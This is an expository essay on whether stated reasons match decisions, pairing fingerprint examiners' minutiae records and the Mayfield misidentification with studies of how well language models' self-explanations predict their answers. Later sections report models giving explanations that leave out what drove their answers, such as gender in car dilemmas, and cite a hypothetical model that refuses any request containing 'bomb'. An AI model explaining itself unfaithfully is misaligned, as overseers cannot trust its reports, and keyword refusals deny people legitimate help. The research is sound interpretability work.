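Part of this error is unavoidable, because examiners departed from the majority view of the pair in 13.0% of decisions, and no rule based only on the prints could have a lower error rate. Predicting from the median count of all the examiners who saw a pair comes close to this limit, with an error rate of 13.6%. The 2013 study found a similar limit for judgments of latent prints, where disagreement between examiners explained about two-thirds of the error that remained after counting minutiae.

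An examiner's own count has an error of 6.0%, below the 13.0% limit, so it must reflect something about the examiner as well as the prints. Ulery and colleagues (2014) take this as a sign that the marks describe the basis for each examiner's decision well. But examiners may also adjust their marks to fit a conclusion, and the researchers found signs of this among examiners who follow a 12-point standard.

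### Which minutiae examiners mark

In the study, differences between the pairs of prints accounted for 65% of the variation in minutiae counts on mated pairs. A general tendency of some examiners to mark more minutiae than others accounted for 11%, and the remaining 24% included examiners' own inconsistency.

The general tendency has a standard deviation of 2.8 minutiae. Since most examiners switch from "inconclusive" to "identification" somewhere between six and nine, marking habits alone can put the same pair on either side of the border. If we add the remaining variation, with its standard deviation of 4.2, the difference between two examiners' counts on the same pair has a standard deviation of

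√(2 × (2.8² + 4.2²)) ≈ 7 minutiae.

One mated pair shows how such differences arise. Of the 11 examiners who received it, seven made an identification. One of the seven marked only four corresponding minutiae because they left out the delta and all the features within it. Another examiner misread the orientation of the print and wrongly excluded it.

Neumann and colleagues found even larger differences, with counts on the same pair ranging from zero to 28. On one mated pair, an examiner made an identification with ten paired minutiae and had marked nearly all of them before seeing the exemplar. Another marked six minutiae on the latent, erased them after seeing the exemplar, and made the same identification with 22 new ones.

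Even two examiners with the same count may have marked different minutiae. Examiners disagree about whether to mark unclear minutiae, what counts as a minutia close to a core or delta, and how much of a broken-up print to use. The researchers could not tell whether examiners saw different features or only recorded them differently, but they warn that either way, a count describes one examiner's marks and not the prints. If a case file lists nine minutiae, a court can conclude that one examiner marked nine, but another might have marked five or 14.

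Differences in marking are also associated with differences in conclusions. In the 2013 study, a second examiner independently marked 421 of the latents. When the two examiners disagreed about a latent's value, the examiner who rated it higher had marked 2.5 more minutiae on average. Some disagreements about sufficiency therefore seem to start with what examiners see or record.

### False identifications with a convincing record

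Examiners in the 2014 study made one false identification in 582 comparisons of nonmated pairs. The examiner who made it had marked 14 corresponding minutiae, the most on any nonmated pair. Examiners had marked none in 89% of the nonmated comparisons.

On mated pairs, examiners who marked 14 corresponding minutiae nearly always made an identification, and the fitted model would put the probability of one at about 99%. In this case, the stated criterion predicted the conclusion, but the conclusion was wrong. A reviewer who checked only whether the count supported the conclusion would have noticed nothing unusual, and the error would have passed a 12-point standard. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

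Neumann's participants made 13 false identifications in 389 nonmated comparisons, 11 of them on the same pair. The researchers describe the records of four examiners who made this mistake. They also used a statistical model to calculate a likelihood ratio for the marks, which is how many times more probable the marks are if the prints share a source than if they do not.

Two of the examiners had each paired a minutia that seemed too far out of position to match. The likelihood ratios for their marks were far below one, which is strong evidence against a common source, so a check with the model could have caught both errors. A third examiner left no marks from the comparison, so a reviewer would have had nothing to check.

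The fourth examiner had discarded the original marks and marked the latent print again to fit the exemplar. The likelihood ratio for the new marks was about 720,000 in favor of a common source, so the statistical check would have supported this error. This examiner also wrote the only detailed justification of the four, which attributed the differences between the prints to pressure and a scar.

### Recorded features are not announced thresholds

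These studies tested the features that examiners recorded, but seldom tested a threshold that the examiners had stated beforehand. In the 2014 study, the researchers fitted the cutoff of eight minutiae to the examiners' answers afterwards. Suppose an examiner says she requires ten matching minutiae but makes an identification whenever she marks seven or more. A fitted cutoff of seven would predict all her conclusions, but her stated rule would be wrong whenever she marked seven, eight or nine.

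Neumann's group asked examiners one relevant question in advance, which was whether they frequently used level-3 detail to make identifications. Of the 146 participants, 62 answered "always" or "often". Neither the participants' answers nor the level-3 detail they reported strongly predicted their conclusions. The question was about their general practice, and they may use such detail mainly on prints clearer than those in the study. Still, the result is a reason to test what examiners say about their methods against their decisions.

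We also can't assume that the results for fingerprints apply to other disciplines. AFTE's criterion for firearms has no unit for counting features, so researchers would first have to decide what examiners should record.

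## When the conclusion shapes the stated criterion

In the 2014 white-box study, an examiner's count of corresponding minutiae predicted the same examiner's conclusion with an error of only 6%. The fit could be this close because examiners base their conclusions on the count, or because they decide early, from a first impression or a few striking features, and then mark enough minutiae to support the decision. Point standards and records of how examiners revise their marks provide evidence that the conclusion partly shapes the count.

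### Counts that jump at the required number

Ulery and colleagues cite a 2011 Interpol survey in which 44 of 73 countries had a point standard, and 24 of those required at least 12 corresponding minutiae. Ten examiners in the white-box study worked under a 12-point standard and kept to it during the test.

An examiner who counts first and then applies a strict rule should make fewer identifications. The other 155 examiners usually made an identification once they had marked eight corresponding minutiae. If the ten had marked the same minutiae as their colleagues, they would have had to answer "inconclusive" on every pair with eight to 11 marked minutiae. Yet the ten identified 69% of mated pairs and the others identified 62%, a difference that is not statistically significant.

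The ten kept up their identification rate because they marked more minutiae. The researchers had chosen pairs with a wide range of minutiae and assigned them evenly, so they expected the counts to form a smooth curve, with about as many 11s as 12s. Instead, the ten were much more likely to mark 12 than 11, and the other 155 much more likely to mark 7 than 6.

Marking more minutiae on every print would raise all the counts without leaving a gap just below 12. The gap suggests that examiners who were already convinced kept looking until they reached the required number. The researchers had picked the ten examiners because they obeyed the rule, which explains why none of them made an identification with 11. But examiners who counted without a conclusion in mind would still have found 11 minutiae on some pairs and called those pairs inconclusive.

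Suppose an examiner marks 10 minutiae in a print, feels sure of her conclusion, then goes back to a blurred corner, finds two more and stops. All 12 marks may be correct, but the total depends on when she stopped looking, so it is a poor measure of how well the prints agree.

Examiners may also mark identifications more carefully than other conclusions, because an identification needs the most support. Someone about to answer "inconclusive" has little reason to mark every minutia. This could explain the jump at seven, where no formal rule applied. Ulery and colleagues still conclude that examiners' decisions appear to influence their counting, so we can't assume that the count caused the decision. They also warn that ten examiners, with 135 comparisons between them, may not represent everyone who works under a point standard.

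### The 16-point rule in England and Wales

British examiners had shown the same pattern under a stricter rule. London's Metropolitan Police began requiring 16 matching points in 1924, which became a national standard in 1953. According to the Court of Appeal in *Smith, R. v* (2011), the aim was to set the number so high that nobody would challenge the evidence. By 1983, a conference had agreed that an identification could be certain with fewer than 16.

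Examiners were therefore often sure of an identification before they had enough points to take it to court. Evett and Williams (1996) visited fingerprint bureaus in Britain and abroad in 1988 and 1989 for their *Review of the Sixteen Points Fingerprint Standard in England and Wales*, and experts from many of these bureaus examined ten sets of prints for them. Examiners working to the 16-point rule avoided counts of 15. The examiners described reaching an "inner conviction" and then using the known print to "tease the points out" of the latent.

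Evett and Williams concluded that point counts do not make sense as a guarantee of quality. They did not recommend dropping the rule at the time, but called for training that encouraged examiners to question dogma. According to Hansard (1998), the record of Parliament, the Association of Chief Police Officers decided in 1994 to rely on examiners' expertise rather than a point count. The change took effect on 11 June 2001, according to Hansard.

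The rule may still have kept weak identifications out of court, because an examiner convinced by six minutiae might be unable to find ten more. But a jury that heard "16 points" would have taken the number as the reason for the identification, even though the examiner was sometimes sure well before finding that many.

### What examiners change after seeing the second print

*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) compares the marks each examiner made on the latent print before and after seeing the exemplar, using 2,957 comparisons from the white-box study. The researchers counted a minutia as moved if the examiner had replaced it with another within half a millimeter, about the width of one ridge. If the new minutia was farther away, they counted one deletion and one addition.

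| Conclusion | Comparisons | Share with minutiae added or deleted | Minutiae added, as a share of those first marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (mated) | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Inconclusive (mated) | 544 | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Exclusion (mated) | 130 | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Inconclusive (nonmated) | 150 | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Exclusion (nonmated) | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |

The 90.3% figure makes the changes sound larger than they were, because it counts an identification even if the examiner added only one minutia. In an average identification, the examiner first marked about 17 minutiae, then added between three and four and deleted one or two.

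Small changes matter most when there are few minutiae to begin with. Examiners made 140 identifications with eight or fewer corresponding minutiae. In 93 of these, they had added at least one of the minutiae after seeing the exemplar. In 85, they had marked fewer than six of the corresponding minutiae before seeing it. In 72% of identifications, examiners also changed minutiae in areas they had painted as clear, which was supposed to mean that they were certain of every minutia there.

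Much of this revision is probably legitimate. An exemplar from the same finger shows an examiner where to look, and the table contains some evidence that this happens. Even when examiners answered "inconclusive", they added minutiae almost three times as often on mated pairs as on nonmated pairs. They did not know which pairs were mated, so the exemplars were probably drawing their attention to real features. Examiners also agreed with one another somewhat more after the changes. A panel that reviewed a small sample found most of the revisions reasonable, but it found a few features that nobody could have detected in the latent without the exemplar.

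The study's one false identification, the one with 14 corresponding minutiae, was the most extreme case of revision. The examiner marked 17 minutiae on the latent print, then deleted 16, moved the other and added 13. The examiner rated the comparison "easy". Of the ten other examiners who received the same pair, eight excluded it and two called it inconclusive.

Heavy revision is an unreliable warning of error. This examiner kept none of the original minutiae in 16 of 22 comparisons, and a laboratory that flagged all 16 would have found one false identification. Other examiners sometimes made extensive changes and were right. Ulery and colleagues suggest looking for examiners who habitually revise far more than their peers. This examiner deleted 7.5 minutiae per comparison, against a median of 0.7.

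Marking may also influence the conclusion. Examiners sometimes judged at first that a latent print was good enough only to exclude someone, then compared it with a mated exemplar. They made an identification in 26% of these comparisons, versus 1.8% in the 2011 black-box study, which did not require marking. The gap was similar on the 83 pairs that both studies used (24% and 3%). For nearly all of these identifications, at least one other examiner reached the same conclusion, so the marking may have helped examiners notice real agreement. Requiring people to record the grounds for a decision may change the decision, possibly for the better.

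### The Madrid error

The FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield shows how examiners can add to their grounds for an identification. After the Madrid train bombings in March 2004, Spanish police found a latent print on a plastic bag of detonators. The FBI searched a database of more than 47 million people, and the computer's list of candidates included Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Three FBI examiners and a fourth, court-appointed examiner attributed the print to him. He had spent 14 days in custody by the time the FBI accepted that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whom the Spanish police had identified.

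Daoud's prints let investigators check each feature against the right finger, which they can seldom do after a wrong identification. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the first examiner had charted 15 minutiae that the latent seemed to share with Mayfield's print. Ten of them corresponded to real features of Daoud's finger, and their positions and the number of ridges between them roughly fitted both men's fingers. Such a close resemblance between different people is extremely rare, and the examiner had good reason to take Mayfield seriously as a candidate.

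The other five minutiae did not exist on Daoud's finger. They were ambiguous or blurred in the latent print, and the Inspector General found little or no support for them without a known print to suggest them. Before the examiner saw Mayfield's print, he had marked seven minutiae for the computer search, and none of these five were among them.

He also reinterpreted five of those original seven. He changed three from a split ridge to an ending ridge and one from an ending to a split, and moved another by one ridge. Each change brought the latent closer to Mayfield's print. Daoud's print later showed that the first interpretation had been correct for four of the five. The Inspector General called the reinterpretation "circular reasoning", because the examiner used Mayfield's print to interpret the latent and then used the latent as evidence against Mayfield.

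The same thing happened with finer details. The examiner first charted five areas of agreement in pores, ridge edges and tiny dots. When the Spanish police disputed the identification in April, he prepared new charts that cited seven. None of these details corresponded to anything in Daoud's prints. The head of the examiner's unit had found one pair of dots "very persuasive", but the dots were missing from a second impression of Mayfield's finger taken on the same day.

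FBI policy at the time required a supervisor's written approval for any identification with fewer than 12 minutiae. The examiner did not need approval with 15, though he would have with ten. The rule therefore might not trigger a review when an examiner has convinced himself that he sees extra minutiae. A review probably would not have helped here, because the unit chief, who would likely have given the approval, had looked at the prints informally and agreed.

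### Writing down the first print before seeing the second

One remedy is to make examiners finish and record their analysis of the latent print before they look at any known print, and record every later change separately. The FBI adopted this "linear" procedure after the Mayfield case, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011). The FBI also introduced blind verification for the riskiest cases, such as those that depend on a single latent print.

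A case from Nottinghamshire shows what can go wrong without such a record. In spring 2007, a fingerprint officer examined a print on a murdered woman's door handle and noted that it had too little detail for a comparison. In February 2008, after the police had charged her neighbor, he spent much of a week on the same photographs and found 12 features that matched the neighbor's finger. A new scanning and printing machine had made the comparison easier, which may explain the change. But he kept no working notes, so the Court of Appeal had no record of which features he had seen in the latent itself and which he had seen only because of the neighbor's print.

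The officer told the court that he avoided marked-up charts because they would influence the two colleagues who checked his work. That worry is sensible, but a laboratory can address it by withholding the chart until the checkers have finished.

Other examiners object to the linear procedure itself. They prefer to move back and forth between the prints, because some features make sense only when seen beside a clear impression. For example, an examiner may be certain that three ridges become two in a smeared area but unable to tell exactly where until they see the exemplar. Correcting the position then does no harm.

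The linear procedure allows revisions but requires examiners to record them. The white-box software enforced the same order of work, and examiners still changed the minutiae they had marked in nine out of ten identifications. One examiner still made a false identification. The procedure makes the changes visible, but somebody has to decide how much change is too much, and the profession's guidance at the time set no limit.

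One possible limit is to count only the minutiae that an examiner marked before seeing the exemplar. The AAFS Standards Board takes this approach in recommending eight minutiae documented during analysis. In the white-box study's false identification, at most one of the 14 corresponding minutiae would have counted. Some correct identifications would also need extra checks, including the 85 in which examiners had first marked fewer than six of the corresponding minutiae. Early records can also be incomplete, because examiners in some agencies mark just enough of the latent to show that it is worth comparing. A minutia "added" later may therefore be one they had already seen.

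### How much examiners know about their own reasons

Even an honest, complete record may not describe how the examiner decided. Searston and Chin (2019), in *The legal and scientific challenge of black box expertise*, argue that experts have little insight into what they rely on, and that they have less as they gain experience. A person who knows that three times four is twelve cannot report any steps that led to the answer. An experienced examiner may likewise recognize that two prints go together because they resemble earlier cases, and mark the minutiae afterwards.

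In an experiment on "choice blindness", researchers showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the swap, and many gave elaborate reasons for a choice they had not made.

Research on fingerprints suggests the same. Experts can distinguish prints even when they have very little time to pick out details. They can also tell whether prints from two different fingers belong to the same person, even though such prints have no corresponding minutiae. Searston and Chin conclude that the features an examiner marks may have little to do with the ones the examiner used, and that a count of similarities can mislead a jury. They accept that examiners are aware of some of what they do, such as how they line up particular features.

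This evidence shows that experts can judge prints without listing features, but an examiner who spends an hour on a smeared latent may work quite differently from one who sees it for a moment. The people in the photograph experiment were explaining a matter of taste, and they had not recorded their reasons before choosing.

The white-box data provide a stronger answer because they show which marks examiners made before seeing the exemplar. Of the minutiae that examiners recorded as corresponding, 73% were marked beforehand and not moved, so the exemplar cannot have suggested them. Examiners added another 20% and moved 7% after seeing it. The close fit between examiners' counts and their own conclusions doesn't show whether the conclusions shaped the counts, since examiners who marked minutiae to suit their conclusions would produce the same fit.

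Most of the recorded grounds are therefore features that examiners saw independently. Searston and Chin could still be right that something else determined the decision, because a minutia can be real and marked early enough without affecting it. The evidence supports a middle position, in which examiners mostly record real features but the final count partly reflects the decision.

### The same problem in an AI model's explanation

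A language model writes text piece by piece, and everything it has already written can influence what comes next. If it answers first and explains afterwards, the answer can shape the explanation, just as an examiner's conviction can shape the count.

Suppose a heart disease model answers yes for every patient over 60 and no for everyone else. One patient is 67, with high cholesterol and normal blood pressure. The model answers yes and gives the high cholesterol as its reason. A second patient has the same readings but is 45. The model answers no and gives the normal blood pressure as its reason. Anyone who saw only the two reasons could guess both answers correctly, even though neither cholesterol nor blood pressure affected the answers.

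Guessing an answer from the explanation written for it is therefore a weak test. The 6% error in the white-box study comes from such a test, which compares each examiner's conclusion with marks from the same comparison. The heart disease model would do worse if readers had to use its explanation for one patient to predict its answer for another. A reader told that high cholesterol decided the first case would wrongly expect a yes for the second patient too.

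Asking for the reasons first does not remove the problem. The reasons can then influence the answer, but the patient's age may already have biased the model toward an answer, and it may produce reasons that support it. Similarly, an examiner who is convinced at a glance still marks the minutiae before reporting the conclusion.

A tester can borrow the practice of documenting the first print. The model reads the patient's record and lists the notable findings before the tester names the disease in question. The tester then asks about heart disease and compares the model's reasons with the list. If the model cites a finding it left off the list, the tester treats it like a minutia added after seeing the exemplar. The question might have drawn attention to a real finding, or the model might have picked the finding to suit its answer. Even a finding on the original list may have played no part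 in the answer. To check, the tester would have to change that finding in the record and ask again.

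## Predicting an AI system's decisions from its explanations

The stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict the model's answer to a different case. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) proposed this test for language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and called it counterfactual simulatability. A counterfactual here is a changed version of the original case, and a model is simulatable if an observer can predict its answers. Chen's group measured how often observers were right after reading the explanation. But observers may predict many answers from general knowledge alone, so Mayne and colleagues also measured how often observers were right without the explanation.

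### How the test works

The 18 models came from five families: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 and Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen 3. They answered two-option questions from seven datasets. Three datasets were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer). The other four covered whether an employee would soon quit, whether a person earned over $50,000 in 1994, whether a bank customer opened a deposit account, and whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit.

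Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of similar cases. Except in the car dilemmas, the cases in a pair differed in no more than two features, such as age and cholesterol. The test of each pair had four steps:

1. The model answers the first case and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, reads the first case, the answer and the second case. It predicts how the first model will answer the second case.
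3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Five different models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their results. For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The difference, 9.55 percentage points, is the simulatability gain. Normalized simulatability gain divides this by the largest improvement that was possible:

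(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without) = (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) ≈ 0.347, or 34.7%.

In 1,000 predictions, the predictors would make 275 mistakes without the explanations and about 180 with them, so the explanations would remove about a third of the mistakes. A score of 100% means the explanations make every prediction correct, and 0% means they don't help. A negative score means predictors do better without them.

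### How much the explanations helped

All 18 models had a positive score, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, which is also fairly small. Across the six Qwen 3 models, the score rose with each increase in size. The proprietary models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 4.5, the top model in its family, scored 28.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8%.

Scores varied more by subject than by model. The average across all models was 42.8% for diabetes but 6.0% for the car dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, although its overall score was 33.7%. A hospital therefore can't assume that a model with a good average score gives good explanations for the hospital's own kind of case.

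The answers that the explanations helped predict were often wrong. No model got more than 61% of the heart disease diagnoses right, which is not much better than tossing a coin. The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Their high-confidence answers were right 57% of the time, and their rare low-confidence answers were right 68% of the time. Yet the explanations helped predictors more when confidence was high (by 11.9 points, against 4.5). A doctor therefore can't tell whether to trust a model's diagnoses from the fact that its explanations predict its behavior.

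The Qwen 3 models' explanations were more useful to predictors than the reasoning text that the models write before they answer, even though the explanations averaged 135 words and the reasoning averaged 722.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

Depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after seeing the explanation in about 5% to 15% of cases. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little too strong because the definition doesn't require that any predictor would have been right without the explanation. Some of these answers may have been hard to predict with or without it.

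One of these cases is the car dilemma in which GPT-5.2 broke its own principle when the researchers swapped the victims' genders. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar reason and made the same switch. Neither model's explanation mentioned gender, but both models killed the men and spared the women each time. The rule "spare the women" would therefore have predicted both of each model's answers, while the stated principle predicted only the first.

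In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000. Its explanation was mainly that she was a manager, and didn't mention race or marital status. For a Black, divorced woman with the same job and education, it predicted the opposite. Since race and marital status both changed, the example doesn't show which of them mattered.

The overall results do not support the impression from such examples that models hide their prejudices. On the income questions, misleading explanations were about equally common whether or not the two people differed in race, sex or age, but more common when they differed in education. On the breast cancer questions, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. The researchers conclude that models mostly struggle to put complicated judgments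 into words.

### A model's own explanations and an outsider's

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by a different model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family. The table shows the normalized gain from each kind of explanation.

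| Model family | Own explanation | Outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

One employee's case shows where the difference comes from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon quit. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed that she had been at the company for less than two years, while Sonnet's stressed that her salary and position were low for her age and education. In the second case, she had instead been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's second answer when given that model's explanation, but not when given the other model's.

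The researchers see this advantage as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model has information about its own decisions that outsiders cannot learn from its answers. The advantage appeared in every family, but it was small, since an outsider's explanation still provided 88% to 95% of the gain. The outsider could only guess at the other model's reasons, so most of the gain doesn't require privileged access.

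Even the remaining advantage doesn't show that a model can observe its own reasoning. In a forum post about their paper, Mayne, Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may have learned about its own habits during training. The advantage may not require even that knowledge. If training has taught GPT-5.2 that new employees tend to quit, it will probably both write about tenure and use it to decide. Likewise, a doctor who has learned to worry about blood pressure will often mention it and act on it without observing her own reasoning.

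Later evidence on privileged access is mixed:

- *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports some evidence for it. Researchers trained models to predict their own behavior. When that behavior drifted, the models' predictions followed it, even though the training examples still described the old behavior.
- Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no evidence for it. They trained two small models to predict their own behavior and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.
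- *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that a model can predict its own answer by working out what it would say, which requires no insight into why. In the tests that this paper examined, a simple statistical model that saw only the inputs did as well as the language models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that privileged access is possible on some tasks but not reliable.

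### The same formula for fingerprint examiners

We can apply the formula to the 2014 white-box study by Ulery and colleagues. Always guessing "identification" was right for 61.9% of decisions, and a rule based on the examiner's own count of corresponding minutiae was right for 94.0%:

(0.940 − 0.619) / (1 − 0.619) ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

When the researchers used one examiner's count to predict another examiner's decision, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 79.6%, a normalized gain of 49%. Both figures are higher than any model's score, but they don't show that examiners state their criteria better than models do.

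The main reason is that an examiner marks the minutiae and reaches the conclusion in the same comparison, so the conclusion can shape the marks. Mayne's predictors instead had to apply an explanation to a new case. The researchers also fitted the cutoff to the same examiner decisions, but that probably helped only a little, since the rule has just two adjustable numbers and there were 2,671 decisions.

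The fingerprint baseline also differs from Mayne's. It makes the same guess for every pair of prints, whereas Mayne's predictors already knew how the model had answered a similar case. The closest fingerprint equivalent is to predict the second examiner's decision from the first examiner's conclusion, which is wrong 20.5% of the time. Adding the first examiner's count lowers the error rate to 20.0%, a gain of about 2% (0.5 / 20.5) instead of the 49% measured from the same-guess baseline.

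A fairer comparison would estimate an examiner's threshold from half of the pairs they judged, then test it on the other half. It would still need a baseline that used the examiner's earlier answers.

### Clinicians and models on the same task

Another way to compare people with models is to give them the same cases. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (August 2026), Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues gave fictional descriptions of people with conditions such as autism, ADHD and dyslexia to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

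The task came from Poland's disability boards, which decide whether a person needs constant or long-term help because of a limited ability to live independently. Participants first rated how well the person functioned, from 1 (significantly impaired) to 5 (very good), then answered yes or no to whether the person needed such help. Each clinician judged ten cases. Each model judged 20, two versions of every case, three times each.

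If the ratings reflect the grounds for the decisions, low ratings should accompany "yes" decisions. The researchers found no significant relationship between ratings and decisions among either the clinicians or the models, and concluded that both groups were inconsistent.

That conclusion may be too harsh. The samples were small, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The researchers also counted how many times each participant answered yes, which suggests they compared participants rather than individual cases. Suppose a physician and a psychologist give the same ratings to the same ten people. The physician says yes to everyone rated 1 or 2, and the psychologist says yes to everyone rated 1, 2 or 3. Each clinician's ratings predict that clinician's decisions perfectly, but someone comparing the two clinicians would see identical ratings and different numbers of yeses.

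The results partly resemble this example. The two professions gave similar ratings, but psychologists said yes in 5.35 cases on average and physicians in 3.67. As with fingerprint examiners, people who see much the same thing may have different thresholds. Analyzing each participant's decisions case by case would show whether that explains the result.

The researchers also asked participants what "basic life needs" means, since the Polish rules use this phrase to define a limited ability to live independently. Most psychologists included emotional and social needs, while most physicians thought mainly of physical ones such as eating, dressing and walking. Most models defined the phrase as the physicians did and granted support about as often. The stated definitions therefore fit the decisions of whole groups, but not always those of individuals. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 included communication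 in its definition but did not grant support more often.

On a questionnaire about willingness to admit being wrong, the models averaged 41 points out of 45 and the clinicians averaged 29. Scores in both groups were unrelated to how well ratings matched decisions.

### Where simulatability gain can mislead

When predictors are already nearly always right, the normalized score exaggerates small changes. If they get 196 of 200 answers right without the explanations and 197 with them, the normalized gain is 25%, but it comes from a single answer. Even a perfectly truthful explanation may produce no gain if the predictor had already guessed the reason.

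The normalized gain depends on which model does the predicting. With explanations, Qwen3-32B's prediction accuracy, averaged over the tested models, rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, a normalized gain of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash, a better predictor, improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, a gain of 23%. When a tested model had kept its answer, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 38.8% of the time without the explanation and 20.4% with it, so part of its gain came from correcting its tendency to predict too many changes. A developer who reports the normalized gain should also name the predictor and report its accuracy with and without explanations.

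A predictor may also ignore the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, had language models predict how other programs would classify texts, such as short biographies by profession. Explanations changed the predictions only a little, apparently because the predictors mostly classified the texts themselves. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the names of the professions with labels such as "Class 1". The best explanation was then one that only revealed which profession each label stood for. The predictors were fairly small, and larger ones may make more use of explanations.

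Inconsistency limits the score a model can reach, as it does for examiners. Mayne and colleagues asked two models the same questions many times and estimated the maximum score at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Both models actually scored about 35%, so inconsistency explains only a minority of the failures.

The choice of similar cases matters just as much. If the second case is too different, the predictor has to know things that the explanation could not be expected to cover. Mayne and colleagues cite Chen's example of a model that explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model will then say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor needs to know what the model thinks a dollar bill weighs. In a separate experiment with Qwen3-32B, the normalized gain fell as the researchers allowed the two cases to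 differ in more features.

Artificial edits can also produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Mayne's group avoided this by taking both cases from existing data, but those data may contain few unusual combinations. If hardly any young patients in a dataset have high cholesterol, the test will seldom expose a model that cites cholesterol but relies on age.

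A high score is also possible when the stated reason had no effect on the answer. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such tests show only that a model's statements and answers are consistent with each other. The results for outsiders' explanations support this argument. An explanation from another company's model predicts the next answer almost as well as the model's own, even though the other model has no access to what drove the answer.

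### Tests since January 2026

Newer models have replaced many of those Mayne and colleagues tested in January 2026, and there seems to be no published rerun on the newer ones. All five predictors were also language models, so the results don't show that a doctor or a hiring manager would predict any better. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used human readers as well as models, and Mayne's group describes its results as positive.

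Karvonen and colleagues tried to predict strange behavior in ordinary use, which is a harder problem. They ran models 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, had another model pick out unexpected behavior, and then edited the prompts to find out what affected it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 runs. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30 runs.

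Karvonen's group then trained two models to explain their own behavior of this kind and gave the explanations to predictors. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The stronger predictors in Mayne's study also gained less, which is a reason for caution about its results. But the two studies differ in the behavior being explained as well as in their predictors. Karvonen's group deliberately looked for surprising behavior, which is harder to explain than a yes-or-no answer about a patient with a dozen listed features.

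Some researchers now use predictability to train models. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring an explanation by how well an outside judge can use it to predict the model's behavior. The paper gives the example of a model that refuses a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". Its explanation would be accurate and make its refusals easy to predict, but the model would refuse a history student's question about the bombing of Dresden and answer a question about nerve gas.

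## Changing the stated reason to see whether the decision changes

An intervention test is designed to check whether the stated reason produced the decision, which even a high simulatability gain doesn't show. The tester changes the feature the model gave as its reason, keeps everything else in the case the same, and submits the altered case with no record of the first answer. The tester then does the same with a feature the model did not mention.

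The heart disease model answers yes for every patient over 60 but gives cholesterol as its reason. If the tester lowers the cholesterol value in a 67-year-old's record, the answer stays yes, but it becomes no if the tester instead changes the age to 45.

This test is hardly possible with fingerprint examiners, who choose which minutiae to add or delete after seeing the exemplar. An experimenter could erase one minutia from a digital image and show the print again months later, but examiners are inconsistent even when the print is unchanged. Detecting the effect of a single minutia would therefore take many repeats, and an examiner who saw the same print that often would recognize it.

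### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A single edit can miss a reason that matters. Suppose a patient has both chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing, and the model answers yes if it finds either one. Deleting either one alone leaves the answer at yes because the other is sufficient.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, therefore measured both properties. For each feature *f*, they calculated two scores:

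- necessity = trials in which changing only *f* changed the answer / all valid trials
- sufficiency = trials in which keeping *f* and removing the other features preserved the answer / all valid trials

In the example, each finding scores 0 for necessity and 1 for sufficiency.

The researchers tested Claude, GPT and Gemini models on two tasks with invented cases. In one, the model was given 18 facts about a client and chose one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it rated how risky a prompt was. Each time, it also ranked the three features that had influenced it most.

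The stated reasons affected the answers. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, changing the top-ranked feature to the most different value available changed the answer 62% of the time, compared with 44% for the second feature and 32% for the third. But models also left out important features. At least one unlisted feature was more necessary than the weakest listed one in 58% of the adviser cases and 26% of the prompts.

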